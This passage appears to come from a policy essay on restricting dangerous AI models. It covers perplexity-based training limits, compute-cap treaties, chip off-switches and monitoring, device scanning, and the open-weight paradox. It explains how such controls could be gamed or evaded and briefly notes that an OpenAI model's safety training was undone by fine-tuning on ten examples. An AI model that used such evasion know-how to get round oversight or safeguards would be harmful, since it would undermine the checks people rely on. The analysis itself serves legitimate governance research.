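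The two camps may disagree less in practice than in their slogans. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and give defenders a head start. Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that well-designed tests before deployment could give defenders more time. The camps disagree mainly about what happens when the delay ends, and whether a government would then give up its new powers or ask for more.

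### Limits agreed before training

Some proposals would act earlier, by keeping developers from training the strongest models until safeguards catch up. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to measure when to stop. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the main training run and before later stages such as reinforcement learning. The logarithm of perplexity is easier to work with:

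log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)

*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) reports the levels at which OpenAI saw new abilities appear on its internal test data. A lower level means better prediction. The middle column converts each level into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

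| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, possibly without tests to measure them |

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Developers would base the limits on perplexity and other measures, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

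Perplexity usually reflects gains from better algorithms, which a training compute threshold misses. For this reason, a commenter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it a much better guide than compute.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting perplexity would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which raises ability without improving the score. Pachocki had conceded part of this, since step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more useful without changing its perplexity.

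Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would leave. Ivanov fitted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's general index to their perplexity and release date. The models had 8 billion to a trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If that carried over to closed models, a limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, particularly once developers had no other way to improve.

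The measure could be trivial to game. In Ivanov's example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. A reliable limit would need outside testers with access to the unmodified model.

This limit would miss small models, much as compute thresholds do. With similar training, a 30-billion-parameter model predicts text less well than a much larger one, so a limit meant for frontier models wouldn't restrict it, and it could keep improving through later training. Qwen 3.5 Flash, whose open version fits on a gaming graphics card, scored 6.7 points below the much larger Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index. If scores at a given perplexity rise by 6.9 points a year, a model with Flash's perplexity would match K2.6's score in about a year.

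A limit at the frontier would still help if it stopped anyone from building a dangerous teacher model to distil. It comes too late for hacking because, according to OpenAI's figures, the big advances occur below 0.80, which its models have already passed, and GLM-5.3 is free to download. A limit could be more useful for abilities that haven't appeared yet.

### Treaties that cap training

Voluntary limits bind only the companies that accept them. Ansari surveys proposals for international agreements, including a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine caps on training operations with licences and a register of advanced chips. Another proposal is for a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and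 restrict research into more efficient training.

A cap of 10^24 would rule out the dense 30-billion-parameter example, at 6.5 × 10^24 operations, but allow the mixture-of-experts version. If algorithms kept doubling in efficiency every 8.4 months, the dense model's abilities would also fit under the cap after about 23 months:

8.4 × log₂(6.5) ≈ 23

This is why such a treaty has to cover research as well as chips. Pilz and colleagues also mention moratoria on specific research areas, for capabilities so dangerous that neither oversight nor defence would be enough.

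Restricting efficiency research would be far more intrusive than counting chips. A researcher can develop a better training method with a few processors and publish it as an ordinary mathematics paper. Such research also lowers electricity use and lets poorer universities take part in AI research. Inspectors would have to judge ideas, and in the United States a ban on publishing them would face the free-speech objections that Daniel Bernstein raised over encryption. Because AI systems now contribute ideas for training algorithms, the rules would also have to cover what companies use their models for internally.

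Small training runs are also easy to hide. At the speed assumed earlier, 100 H100 chips could train the mixture-of-experts model in about six months, and inspectors who look only for giant data centres would miss a cluster that small. Eight such chips in a basement would need more than six years, so treaty inspectors wouldn't have to search every home to slow people who train from scratch. The treaty would do nothing to stop somebody from fine-tuning an existing model.

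Governments would have to agree first. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese participants explore whether their countries could coordinate against misuse by such groups. Neither government gains when terrorists use AI to help them develop weapons, so this is a more promising subject than limits on each other's armies. But Ansari reports that even a supporter of nuclear-style institutions for AI expects them to take years or decades to build.

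### Controls in the chips

Treaty inspectors would need a way to check what chips are doing. Ansari rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale, from currently deployable to speculative.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | Miss privately owned machines |
| Software that recognises AI training from usage patterns | Deployable with cooperative customers | Untested against deliberate disguise |
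| Tracking a chip's location by signal delay | Near-term | Possible spoofing |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Off-switches that need a renewed licence | Needs research | Tampering, and objections from importing countries |
| Several governments jointly approving each training run | Speculative | No prototype and no agreed way to share control |

Some monitoring of AI chips is already practical in data centres. Classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic. Several dozen servers could check where chips are by timing their replies, since no signal travels faster than light. This would cost an estimated total of less than $1 million over several years.

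One off-switch design puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, which together would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. Each block stops working when its licence runs out. The design doesn't have to withstand every attack, because opening up thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for most states. Tampering would mainly need to leave damage that inspectors can see.

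The larger problem is how long such mechanisms would take. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, but the projections for when a model with GLM-5.3's abilities could run on a gaming card ranged from 2027 to 2029.

Consumer devices would take longer still, if they were covered at all. Nobody can add a security block to a card already in somebody's computer, and a 24-gigabyte card bought in 2022 will run a 15-gigabyte model for as long as the card works. New rules could raise the price of old cards. Most of the mechanisms are also designed to detect training, while a home user only needs to run the finished model. Ansari finds almost no published work on using hardware to govern that stage.

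Phones and laptops contain protected areas of the processor that could in principle check what the rest of the machine is running, but researchers have repeatedly broken them. Intel's version, SGX, suffered a series of attacks, and tests of similar systems in smaller devices still find design flaws. A device's owner is the hardest attacker to defend against because they have unlimited time and physical access.

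### Scanning the device

A government could require operating systems to scan people's disks for banned models. The nearest precedent is Apple's plan, announced in August 2021, to have iPhones check photos against a database of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the matching software and produced unrelated pictures that it treated as identical. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 after objections from security experts and privacy groups.

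Models would be harder to match than photos, because a scanner could recognise quantized or fine-tuned copies only by comparing the weights more loosely or testing how the model behaves. If the scanner checked a billion computers and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 each year, 10,000 people a year would come under suspicion. Anyone could avoid the scanner by installing an operating system without it or keeping a computer offline.

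Scanning software would reduce everyone's privacy, since it has to read private files to find the few prohibited ones. A government could later add political documents to the list of files it searches for, and users couldn't easily tell. The scanner would also create a security risk, because it needs deep access to the machine and regular instructions from outside. A hacker who took control of those instructions could reach every computer that received them. A ban on possessing model weights, which are files of numbers and in some cases useful for lawful research, would invite the same constitutional challenges as restrictions on encryption code and printable guns.

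In a much milder version, popular programs for running models could refuse known dangerous files by default, the way browsers warn about malicious downloads, without reporting anything to anyone. This would impose little burden, but it would do little beyond deterring casual users.

### The open-weight paradox

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access can make AI less safe. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a paper by Santana Gomes with the same title as the LessWrong essay on export rules, holds that many people who can't get a model legitimately will turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers or unofficial copies, where nobody monitors them.

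The paper cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Restrictions would also hurt countries with little hardware the most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer AI processors. For many of the rest, a small open-weight model is the only capable one they can run and adapt under their own control.

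The evidence shows that some people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total danger, because it leaves out everyone who gave up. If a ban stopped 90 percent of would-be users and drove the other 10 percent underground, authorities would see less, but there would still be much less misuse.

Moving people from a monitored cloud service to a hidden one loses information, but this argument is weakest for a model that runs on a laptop, because a person using an open-weight model at home was never monitored. Pilz and colleagues add that publishing a model's weights immediately ends the preparation period.

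Santana Gomes also notes that closed models share some of this weakness. In one experiment, researchers undid the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's fine-tuning service, using ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. OpenAI could respond by closing the service or screening the examples, options that the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't have.

Santana Gomes prefers to keep weights open and move the safeguards into the hardware. This conflicts with Ansari's timetable, since the necessary chips don't exist and old ones will remain in use for years. Santana Gomes also suggests pairing restrictions with monitored and subsidised access, which could start much sooner. A health ministry in a poorer country could use a strong hosted model at low cost while the weights stayed private. The ministry would still depend on a foreign company, and after the worldwide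 shutdown of Anthropic's models in June, it would have good reason to keep an older open model as a backup.
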